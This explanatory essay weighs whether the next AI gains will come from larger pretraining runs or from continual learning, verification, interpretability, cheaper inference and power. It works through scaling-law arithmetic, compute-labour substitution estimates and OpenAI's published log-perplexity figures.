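# Does the next phase of AI progress depend more on model scale or on continual learning, verification, interpretability, inference cost and energy?

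## The claim, who makes it, and the terms it uses

Large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in text and predict what comes next. Since about 2020, the standard way to improve them has been to make them bigger and train them on more text. A model's size is its count of parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview of the dispute from the AI news site Transformer.

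Some researchers now think this recipe has already produced most of its gains. In its full form, their claim is that the next gains in AI will come less from larger models than from five other things: continual learning, formal verification, interpretability, cheaper inference and new electric power for data centres. Continual learning means that a model picks up lasting knowledge and skill after release without losing what it knew. Formal verification uses machine-checked proofs to show that a statement follows from axioms or that a program meets its written specification. Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal states represent and how they produce its output. Inference is the running of a finished model. The opposing view is that larger and better pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, still produces most of the gains.

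The claim combines several positions, and a reader can accept the part about continual learning while rejecting the part about interpretability. Its best-known sympathisers each argue for one or two items on the list, or for something that isn't on it, such as a better grasp of the physical world.

### How a model is made and run

A developer first collects a very large body of text and code and splits it into sub-word units called tokens. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, describes tokens as what a language model really predicts. In pretraining, the network takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. The training algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the actual next token a little more probable, and repeats this across trillions of tokens.

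Developers track the process with log-perplexity, the average error of those predictions on text that the model has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(correct token)

where the sum runs over the n tokens of the test text. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a value of 1 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37%. Zero would mean perfect prediction, which nobody expects, because text is partly unpredictable and no one knows by how much.

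A pretrained model continues text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant and is not especially good at working through a long problem. Post-training, which covers everything a developer does to the weights (also called parameters) after pretraining, is meant to fix that. An early form was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Increasingly, developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running a test or checking a proof. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and has since started Safe Superintelligence, described the basic procedure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*. The model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps to produce a solution. A grader then scores the solution, and that single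 score becomes the training signal for every step, so the model learns nothing until the solution is scored.

The Decoder reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Nature that human feedback can handle messier problems but doesn't scale as well as classic reinforcement learning, which works best where right and wrong are clear. According to Transformer, verifiable rewards explain much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but most of what a model knows still comes from pretraining.

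Then the developer releases the model, and the weights, which are the same for every user, stop changing. A model can still use what it reads during a session (in-context learning), but that information stays in the context window, the limited stretch of text the model can take in at once, and does not change the weights. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has compared the current workarounds to duct tape. In Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, an interview with the start-up incubator, he complained that developers put everything into the window, including what is unimportant or wrong. By his reckoning, a window of a million tokens holds only about 20 minutes of live video. Finding the right item in a larger window would also take some computation each time, even if the storage were perfect.

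Inference is the last stage, and it continues as long as anyone uses the model. The network produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again to produce the next. Recent "reasoning" models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so a hard question can use far more inference compute than an easy one.

### The arithmetic of training and running

Researchers measure all this work in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer spends on training a model. Two rules of thumb cover most of what an outsider needs:

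- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute per generated token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The 2 comes from what a parameter does. For each token, it multiplies one number, and the network adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Training needs this forward pass too, followed by a backward pass that works out how the error depends on each parameter. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the algorithm has to calculate the effect of the parameters and also the effect of the signals passing between layers. Two plus four makes six. (Both rules leave out some work that grows with the length of the context, so they run low for very long inputs.)

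The word "active" matters because many current models are sparse, meaning that a routing step sends each token through only part of the network. For these models, the training rule also uses the number of active parameters.

Take three invented models:

| Model | Training tokens | Training compute | Compute per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters, all active | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
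| 50 billion parameters, all active | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| 100 billion parameters, 10 billion active | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |

The first two models take the same compute to train, though one has half the parameters and takes half as much compute to run. The first and third have the same number of parameters but differ tenfold in training compute. "Larger" is therefore ambiguous, because model scale can refer to parameters, training tokens or training compute, and a developer can raise one while holding another constant or cutting it.

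By the same rules, training takes 6 × parameters × training tokens of compute, and running the model takes 2 × parameters × generated tokens. Running it therefore overtakes training once the model has generated three times as many tokens as it trained on, which for the first model in the table is 30 trillion. A popular product can generate that many, and a developer who expects it to has a good reason to train a smaller model for longer. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, explains this sort of reasoning to Patel in a blackboard lecture, *Reiner Pope*. He discusses the possibility that, because of reinforcement learning, developers train models 100 times past the point that would be optimal if pretraining were the only cost.

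According to an analysis of leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. To keep up the growth of earlier GPT models, GPT-5 would have needed a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take a standard laptop 30 million years. By the first rule, that much compute would train a model with a trillion active parameters on about 167 trillion tokens.

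### Where the main researchers stand

The case for scale is older than ChatGPT. The journalist Kevin Roose, in *The Essay That Started the AI Race*, traces it to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, wrote for his colleagues at OpenAI. Amodei thought most researchers were being too clever. He compared intelligence to a snowflake, which people can grow by setting up the right chamber and waiting, but can't assemble from bits of ice with tweezers. His conditions go beyond compute and parameters to include the training target and the quantity of experience, so much of today's reinforcement learning would fit his hypothesis.

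Pachocki holds a current version of this view. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (late 2026), he describes AI development as building a large computer, pretraining a model on it, and then using prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to draw out abilities the model already has. He treats falling log-perplexity as the best single guide to progress and publishes OpenAI's figures, which have dropped below 0.8. He also concedes that step-by-step reasoning has greatly increased what models can do without lowering log-perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the figures but objected that a measure of pretraining alone leaves out at least half of what matters.

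The other side's slogan comes from Sutskever, who told Patel in November 2025 that roughly 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers." He argues that pretraining data is finite and that the scale is already very large. He said another hundredfold increase would make a difference, but he doesn't believe it would transform everything. He thinks the deepest problem is that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. Compute still matters in this argument, and he noted that companies were reportedly already spending more of it on reinforcement learning than on pretraining.

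Others think something different is missing. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He thinks AI needs a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets a system predict the results of its actions, and his start-up AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to pursue the idea. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wants systems that learn from their own trial and error. His essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods with lots of computation beat hand-built cleverness, is a central text for believers in scale. Yet the long-standing critic Gary Marcus writes in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that Sutton expressed serious concerns about the current approach in his keynote at the NeurIPS conference. Sara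 Hooker, who led research at Cohere before co-founding Adaption Labs, favors systems that keep adapting to the people and conditions around them. Patel's own candidate is continual learning, because a model does not get better at a job over months the way a new employee does.

Hassabis sits between the camps. In the same Y Combinator interview, released on 29 April 2026 as *How to Build the Future* (2026), he said he was pretty sure that large-scale pretraining, human feedback and chain-of-thought reasoning would all be part of the final architecture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across the board. He listed continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency as unsolved. He put the odds at "about 50-50" between existing techniques scaling up to solve these problems "with some innovation" and one or two big ideas still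 being missing. Second-hand accounts tend to omit the phrase "with some innovation", which means that the first outcome includes a stream of smaller inventions as well as scaling.

He has leaned further towards the sceptics elsewhere. In a conversation with the newsletter Big Technology, which CMSWire also carried, he saw plenty of room for improvement in known techniques but subscribed to the idea that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs. He said that, if pushed, he would probably side with those who think they are necessary.

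### A survey of researchers

The most widely cited poll on the question appeared in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society. The poll had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students (AAAI, 2025). 67% were affiliated mainly with academia and 19% with corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Frank Landymore paraphrases the relevant question as whether "scaling up" current AI approaches could lead to AGI (*Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*). Of those who answered, 76% called success "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The report, by 24 senior researchers, identifies some of the same gaps as Hassabis does: The Decoder lists weak long-term planning, no continuous learning and no structured memory of past episodes.

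That lopsided result deserves some discounting. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning, so the 76% may describe well under 475 people. The sample also leaned towards methods that the big AI companies have mostly left behind. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic AI, the older tradition built on explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. The survey also predates the 2026 models whose mathematical results Pachocki credits to better pretraining.

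The wording also limits what the result shows. "Current AI approaches" includes reinforcement learning and everything else in use at the time, so a "no" is not a judgment specifically about larger language models. AGI is also different from the next round of progress, so a respondent could tick "very unlikely" and still expect the next few years' gains to come mainly from bigger training runs.

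## What it can mean for one factor to matter more than another

Sutskever can credit scaling with the gains of recent years and still doubt that scaling much further would transform AI, because what scaling has already contributed is a separate question from what the next increase would add. "Matters more" has at least four senses, and a factor can rank first in one sense and last in another.

### Four senses of "more"

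In the historical sense, one factor matters more than another if it accounts for a larger share of past gains. Researchers can estimate this share, with difficulty, but it is a poor guide to future gains. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which presents economic models of how AI might speed up its own development, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a network's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels now reach 50% efficiency, future work can at most double their efficiency, however much past work improved it. They suspect that better filtering of pretraining text was also a one-time boost.

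A research manager cares more about the return on the next dollar. Economists approach this through elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result that if a developer spends its budget as well as it can, each input's elasticity equals its share of the budget. A manager who could get more progress by moving a dollar from chips to salaries would keep moving money until the last dollar bought the same amount of progress in both. In a company that spends well, the next dollar is therefore worth the same everywhere, so anyone who says it would do more in continual learning than in pretraining is making the stronger claim that the companies have their budgets wrong, which may be true.

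The answer also depends on how much the manager has already spent. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, then levelled off in the low thousands of dollars per run. Early dollars did more when they went to agents, and later ones did more when they went to people. (The agents' curve comes from a single run.)

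A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits the pace of progress. For example, a finished data centre full of chips would sit idle until it was connected to the grid, even if electricity accounted for almost none of the developer's past gains and spending more on it would not help this year. Time can also be a binding constraint. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a training run can take three months or more. That could limit the pace even if research itself became much faster.

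Finally, a factor can be necessary for a stated goal. A model that gets better at a job over months needs continual learning by definition, even though models have come this far without it, but a model that proves one open conjecture may not. Knowing that a factor is necessary also doesn't establish how much of it is needed. For example, every language model needs chips, electricity and text, but that doesn't help anyone decide which to spend the next billion dollars on.

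### Which comparisons make sense

Two factors are easier to rank when they can vary separately, but the five in the claim often can't. Pretraining uses compute, which needs electricity, so some of the power capacity that companies build for AI supports scale. Inference cost depends partly on model size, so making inference cheap partly means keeping the model small.

The other three factors differ in kind. Continual learning is an ability that comes from research and training, so a company can't buy it by the unit. In verification, a proof checker can supply the reward during reinforcement learning, and it can also check finished work that a person would otherwise have to read. Interpretability is knowledge about a model, and what it adds to capability depends on how people use it.

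Some comparisons between factors make sense. A developer with a billion dollars can ask whether to spend it on a larger pretraining run or on research into continual learning. The developer can also ask whether a given quantity of chips would do more in pretraining or in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, since both use FLOP, or whether a particular goal is reachable without interpretability. But power and scale can't be compared until someone specifies what the power is for, and asking whether continual learning matters more than scale compares a result with a means of achieving it.

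The remaining choice is largely between bigger training runs and better methods. Better methods come from researchers, who need compute for their experiments. Economists have been debating the closely related question of how far research labour can substitute for compute.

### Complements and substitutes

Most of that argument uses one formula. Let K be compute for experiments, L research labour and Y the pace of progress. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, combines them like this:

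Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here α is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and if it is below 1 they are complements. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which economists call Cobb–Douglas.)

Take a lab with ten units of labour, one unit of compute and equal weights on the two. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2KL/(K + L). The lab starts at 20/11, or 1.82. Doubling labour takes it to 40/21, a gain of 5%. Doubling compute takes it to 40/12, a gain of 83%. If σ is 2, the order flips:

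| | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting output | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| After doubling labour | 1.90 (+5%) | 7.49 (+73%) |
| After doubling compute | 3.33 (+83%) | 5.24 (+21%) |

If the inputs are complements, the lab gains most from adding the one it has less of, whereas if they are substitutes, it gains most from adding the one it has more of, because that input already accounts for most of its output. Had the lab started with one unit of each, doubling either would have raised output by 33% with complements and 46% with substitutes. These figures are close, so an outside observer can learn little about which case applies from a company that keeps its inputs in balance.

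When inputs are complements, holding one fixed also caps output. If σ is 0.5 and compute stays at one unit, this lab's output never reaches 2, no matter how many researchers it hires.

### Can researchers replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI companies from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used more of it per employee. The more strongly compute per employee responds to relative prices, the higher σ is. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and labour easy substitutes.

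They then changed one assumption. Researchers may need near-frontier experiments, meaning ones close to the size of the largest models, more than they need compute as such, and these experiments get more expensive as the models grow. With this change, the same data gave a nearly opposite answer. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which the theory doesn't allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

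Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimates still hold if the true ratio was not a third, as long as it was constant. They may not hold if it changed over time, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier estimate could then be badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the regression's very close fit is weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. That implies a much higher ratio of research to training compute than a third, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of "research". Whitfill and Wu also co-authored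 the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

An alternative is to borrow σ from other industries. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) applies such values to a case where compute stays fixed and the supply of brilliant AI researchers becomes unlimited. With equal weights and a balanced start, the top speed is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. A ρ of −0.2 gives 32 times, −0.4 gives about 6 times and −1 gives only 2.

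Davidson finds the low ceilings hard to believe. Unlimited skilled labour could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop the hopeless ones early and optimise all the software involved, and workers in a washing-machine factory have no real equivalent to these options. The factory data also cover increases in the number of workers, but not in their intelligence or speed, and often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. Estimates over longer periods tend to show easier substitution, since firms reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. He puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which means the inputs are weak complements.

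A commenter on Davidson's post made what may be the best argument against strong complementarity. Compute for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, while research labour has grown by perhaps three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become a bottleneck long ago and extra compute should be nearly useless, yet companies keep buying it. Davidson accepted this as an objection to the simple version of the model, but thought it had less force if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has probably not grown much.

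But that fact also supports the opposite view. If near-frontier experiments had been both essential and scarce, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and Davidson argues that it didn't. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that the experiments we call "small" have grown. An experiment on a few hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips is small compared with a GPT-4 training run, but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier, and may be large enough to show which methods work at scale. Researchers who don't need frontier-sized experiments may therefore still need a lot of compute.

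Even in the middle case, research effort would improve software much less without more compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate how much software efficiency improves when research effort doubles. A "return" of 1 means that efficiency doubles too, and above 1 software progress can accelerate itself. Chan and colleagues report that their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields. These figures assume that research effort can grow with the number of AI researchers alone. Ho and Whitfill infer from spending shares that compute accounts for about two thirds of the elasticity of research effort. With a Cobb–Douglas function and fixed compute, only the remaining third contributes to growth, which cuts the returns to between 0.4 and 0.63.

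Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier runs. In a METR note (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham review the possible bottlenecks, including data, training compute and experiments, and find the evidence for none of them overwhelming. The missing evidence should be obtainable. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing what they invent. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

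### Holding model scale at its present level

The counterfactual test measures a factor's importance by how much progress would be lost if that factor stayed at today's level while the others kept improving. For model scale, this means supposing that no training run ever uses more compute than today's largest.

Cunningham and colleagues collect the two growth rates needed for a first estimate. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. A common estimate for pretraining is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Effective compute, the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, therefore grows about 12- to 15-fold a year. If scale were frozen, it would grow threefold. Capability scores have tended to rise with the logarithm of compute, so comparing the logarithms of these growth rates shows how much progress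 would be lost. Freezing scale would remove a little under 60% of the yearly gain, or about 40% with the highest efficiency estimate Cunningham and colleagues list, which is tenfold a year across all of a developer's methods.

This assumes that new algorithms are as useful with scale frozen as with scale growing, which is doubtful, because many methods help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A equals T, after which capability stays at T² until compute increases. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that freezing scale makes new algorithms less useful, but expects the effect to be small if companies compare models no more than a year apart. In his hypothetical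 example, the new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient when the company judges them on the latest, larger run, and 2.5 times when it uses the previous year's compute.

The effect of freezing the size of training runs also depends on how developers use their chips. If they kept buying hardware, they could use the additional chips for experiments. In the version of Whitfill and Wu's model where near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, a freeze would speed up the search for better methods, because the size of those experiments would stay fixed while developers could run more of them.

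A freeze on all compute would be much harsher. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress comes from experimental compute. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. In an illustrative slowdown, models that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

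Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives some reason to expect less damage. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in the well-documented models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated that developers could still have made half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. That half may not account for half of the benefit, though. Josephson's team used a small version of GPT-2 to test three methods that work at any model size, and together these reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. He credits the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with a reduction by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale.

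Cunningham and colleagues examine whether better methods could keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in human labour or training compute. In the loop they study, better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help to improve the algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Models have gained about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in compute, and algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point therefore has to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude, and the company's models had risen by 16 points since early 2025, so the gain was roughly 9% a point. The self-reported fourfold figure is probably too high. On these numbers, progress would continue for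 a while if scale were frozen, but it would slow down. Cunningham and colleagues also think that the effect per point is growing, so the same freeze might slow progress less in a few years.

This test can count the same progress towards both factors, as an example with the CES formula shows. With σ at 0.5 and one unit each of compute and labour, doubling both doubles output. Doubling labour alone raises output by only a third, so holding compute fixed removes two thirds of the gain. Holding labour fixed instead also removes two thirds, so the two factors together appear to account for 133% of the gain. A large loss from freezing scale is therefore compatible with an equally large loss from freezing methods.

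People would also adapt to a shortage of compute. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, expect developers to offset part of it by investing more in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because runs kept growing, and that with compute fixed they might look for methods suited to small ones. The loss in the first year could then overstate the yearly loss over a decade, unless the easy improvements run out first.

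The goal can change which factor matters most. A company that only wants to offer today's abilities at a lower price doesn't need more scale. A company that wants AI to improve training code is working on tasks whose results can be checked quickly and easily, where Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term. They are less confident about the broad abilities that most of the economy would pay for, where a shortage of data could hold models back even if algorithms kept improving.

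## What larger models and pretraining runs have delivered

The case for larger training runs rests on a pattern called a scaling law. As developers add parameters, training tokens or both, a language model's loss, or log-perplexity, falls along a smooth curve, and the curve holds over a very wide range of sizes. The pattern is empirical, so it could stop holding at some larger size, but developers have staked very large sums on it.

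### The scaling law

The usual form is:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little text. A and B set the size of these extra losses, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers find the five constants by training many smaller models and fitting the curve to their losses.

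This example uses round constants similar in size to those in published fits: E = 1.7, A = B = 400, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The hypothetical starting model has 100 billion parameters (N) and is trained on 10 trillion tokens (D). Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so ten times the compute allows ten times the parameters, ten times the tokens, or about 3.2 times as much of each.

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
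|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 1.864 |
| Ten times the compute, all on parameters | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 1.825 |
| Ten times the compute, all on tokens | 100 billion | 100 trillion | 1.821 |
| Ten times the compute, split evenly | 316 billion | 31.6 trillion | 1.816 |

With an even split, the loss falls by 0.049, which is under 3% of the total but 30% of the distance to the floor. A further tenfold increase would lower it by only another 0.034. Even when the scaling law holds exactly, each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by less, so a flattening curve does not by itself show that scaling has failed.

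The law is useful because a large run is too expensive to attempt twice. The online textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* explains that a developer fits the curve to a series of small models, then risks a year of computing time on the extrapolation.

This lets the developer forecast average prediction error, but not which abilities the finished model will have. The average gives a closing bracket the same weight as the token on which a whole proof depends, so a tiny improvement in loss could come from better punctuation or from better mathematics. In Pachocki's rough history in OpenAI's post, GPT-2 was arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. He stresses that nobody could have known in advance which ability would arrive at which loss. The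 AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose reaction Zvi reproduces, likewise said that not one person on Earth had predicted it.

### The case that scale is fading

The formula illustrates Sutskever's worry about finite data. Suppose the developer in the example can't find more than 10 trillion tokens. The text penalty then stays at 0.092 however large the network gets, and the loss can never drop below 1.792. Even an infinitely large model would reduce the loss by only about 1.5 times as much as the balanced tenfold run did.

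But the formula treats every token as equally useful, and developers can work around a shortage by filtering out junk, repeating good text, generating synthetic text with existing models, or adding other media. The supply of text is still finite, but because of these methods, nobody can work out when pretraining will stall just by counting the words on the internet.

In late 2024, Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and press leaks suggested the same at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reviewed these reports in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*. It allowed that the plateau might be real, but argued that pretraining was only one stage of development and that post-training and longer reasoning were still delivering gains. It also quoted Sutskever's remark, which second-hand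 accounts tend to omit, that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

Marcus sees a textbook case of diminishing returns in the GPT models, according to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an essay on the investment case for scaling. He argues that anyone could notice the leap from GPT-1 to GPT-4 without a benchmark, but that finding the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took careful measurement.

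GPT-5 poses another problem for the case for scale. By outside estimates, OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, yet GPT-5 was the better model. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model. The argument is that OpenAI would have done a larger run than GPT-4.5's if it had expected the results to justify it.

OpenAI may have held back in 2025 for at least two other reasons. Running a larger model for hundreds of millions of users is expensive. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was also new, and a developer might well have got more from spending its next billion dollars there. Neither reason implies that a larger run would have given disappointing results.

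*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, offers a less flattering explanation. It says it was common knowledge that OpenAI had spent two years trying and failing to scale up pretraining. If so, this was an engineering failure at one company and is little evidence of what a successful run could do. It is hard to tell from released models alone whether a company scaled up and gained nothing or never managed to scale up.

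### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker makes the argument most concretely in her essay "On the slow death of scaling". The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperforms Falcon, which has 180 billion, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion, outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she plots two years of submissions to a public leaderboard of open models and finds a systematic trend of compact models overtaking much larger predecessors.

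The comparison is valid, but parameter counts exaggerate the difference in scale. Meta reported training Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers reported 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule, estimated training compute is 7 × 10²³ FLOP for the small Llama and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Falcon therefore has more than 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much training compute.

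Falcon lost despite its fivefold advantage. With the illustrative constants above, the scaling law predicts a lower loss for Falcon than for Llama, 1.88 against 1.95, so Llama's extra tokens alone don't explain its win. The two models must also differ in something the formula holds constant.

Much of the progress in pretraining probably comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected a published training recipe and a public text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of recipe and corpus. Because the training texts differed, they couldn't compare the models by their loss on one fixed text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Six years of improvements in data raised performance as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, while improvements in architectures,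 optimisers and settings over the same period were equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase.

The benchmark scores were noisy, and Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, tens of thousands of times less than the small Llama needed, so the ratio could be quite different at full size. But a 12-fold advantage from data would more than offset a fivefold disadvantage in compute, which is enough to invalidate Hooker's inference. Each of her pairs compares a newer model with an older one, so the pairs can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the years in between.

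Small models also benefit directly from large ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, which gives it a much richer signal than raw web text. A distilled model's score is therefore partly a result of earlier spending on scale, and it would be odd to count that score as evidence against having built the large model.

A fairer test changes only the model's size and keeps the year, data and training recipe fixed. Meta did roughly this when it released Llama 3 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger one scored higher on the benchmarks Meta published, as the scaling law would suggest.

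Hooker is right that parameter count is a poor guide to quality when comparing models from different years, and a buyer who picks a model by size will often pick a bad one. She is also right that scaling laws predict loss reliably but performance on actual tasks much less so. But her leaderboard cannot show that a 180-billion-parameter model built with today's data and methods would fail to beat today's 8-billion-parameter one.

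There is also some evidence that scale helps in areas developers weren't targeting. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that Sunday, a robotics start-up, got its best results by scaling up pretraining and then tuning the model on a small amount of its own high-quality data. The same issue quotes Anthropic, which says it made no concerted effort to improve its models' performance with robots and credits the improvement to "much more general scaling". Both companies are describing their own products, and "general scaling" could include a lot of reinforcement learning.

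### OpenAI's loss figures

Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge pretraining at the big companies from released products and leaks. Then OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not yet post-trained. OpenAI tested them on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had held out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

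GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The models of 2026 went below 0.8, and one of them reached about 0.76.

OpenAI's post doesn't give the base of the logarithm. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the natural logarithm, the normal choice in machine learning. Sebastian Raschka writes textbooks on how to build language models. On that reading, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss:

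- GPT-3.5: e^0.99 ≈ 2.69
- the 0.76 model: e^0.76 ≈ 2.14

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between. It fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the later model, and the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. The difference compounds with each token, so over 100 tokens a gap of 0.23 nats per token means that the later model gives the actual code a probability about ten billion times higher.

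Pachocki's strongest evidence for the importance of loss comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year, and he writes in the company's post that groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another once it upgraded to the model with a loss of 0.76. He also argues that a benchmark is useful for only some generations of models, since it would make little sense to give GPT-2 a modern exam, whereas OpenAI has used the same loss measure to guide its research for years. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which abilities. He wants developers to agree on limits tied partly to this measure.

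The mathematics results are impressive evidence, but they are a single case. The system that solved the problems combined a pretrained model with reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and OpenAI hasn't said whether the reinforcement learning and reasoning stayed the same through the upgrade. If they improved too, the lower loss explains only part of the success.

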